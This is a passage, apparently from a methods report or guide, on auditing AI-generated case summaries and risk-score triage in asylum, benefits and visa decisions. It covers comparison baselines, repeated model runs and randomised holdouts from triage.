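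McNemar's test would also find nothing if the summaries caused 15 wrong refusals and 15 wrong grants, because the two columns would balance. To detect these errors, the agency needs a comparison group of claims that two officials each decide from the full file. More disagreement between summary-based and full-file decisions than between two full-file decisions would show that the summaries were changing decisions in both directions. Lee and colleagues had such a baseline, because their models also judged each full text a second time.

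When an AI makes the decision, an agency can learn more about a single case, for example by running the model 100 times on the summary and 100 times on the full file. If the model refused the claim 90 times from the summary and 20 times from the file, the summary very probably caused the refusal.

Second decisions by humans take a lot of time. UK caseworkers in the asylum pilot took about 72 minutes to review a transcript without a summary. At that rate, reading 500 files would take 600 hours, as much time as the summaries would save on nearly 1,600 cases. The agency would get more from the second decisions if it then compared the summaries with the files in the 42 disputed claims. If the summaries left out a specialist's letter in many of the 30 extra refusals, the agency would know what to fix and could reopen those claims.

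Officials who know they are part of a test may read more carefully than usual, which could hide the problem. The full file may also be incomplete. If both officials distrust people from the claimant's neighbourhood, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Letting some cases skip triage

Having a second official decide the same cases doesn't reveal the effect of triage if both officials receive the same flag or work in the same queue. To reveal it, the authority has to change how cases are routed, which it can do by letting a random share skip triage.

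Suppose the visa office's software now chooses 1,000 applications for closer scrutiny according to a risk score, and no longer at random. The office picks 200 of the 1,000 at random and sends them through the ordinary queue, without telling the officers. Officers refuse 30% of the 800 that get the extra scrutiny. Two possible results for the other 200 would mean very different things:

- If officers refuse 28% of them, the flagged applications were mostly weak to begin with, and the flag made little difference.
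- If officers refuse 16%, the extra scrutiny raised the refusal rate by about 14 points, give or take 6. It would account for roughly 112 of the 240 refusals among the 800.

The comparison can separate these explanations because the 200 and the 800 differ only by chance and by the route they took.

The result would not show whether the 112 extra refusals were wrong. Some of those applicants may have had forged bank statements that only a close look would reveal. The office could ask a panel to examine a sample from both routes, with equal time for each application and no sign of which route it had taken.

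Skipping the sorting may let a few bad applications through. The office can limit this risk by still checking everyone for criminal records and similar dangers. The lottery can only spare applicants scrutiny, though some may still object to it. Without it, the office doesn't know whether the scrutiny is justified.

The office could also send a small random share of unflagged applications for close scrutiny, to learn what the software misses. The share should be small because those applicants would have a better reason to complain. But the office would then have outcomes for flagged and unflagged applicants under both levels of scrutiny. If it used those cases to set next year's risk scores, it would avoid the feedback loop that campaigners saw in the UK's streaming tool.
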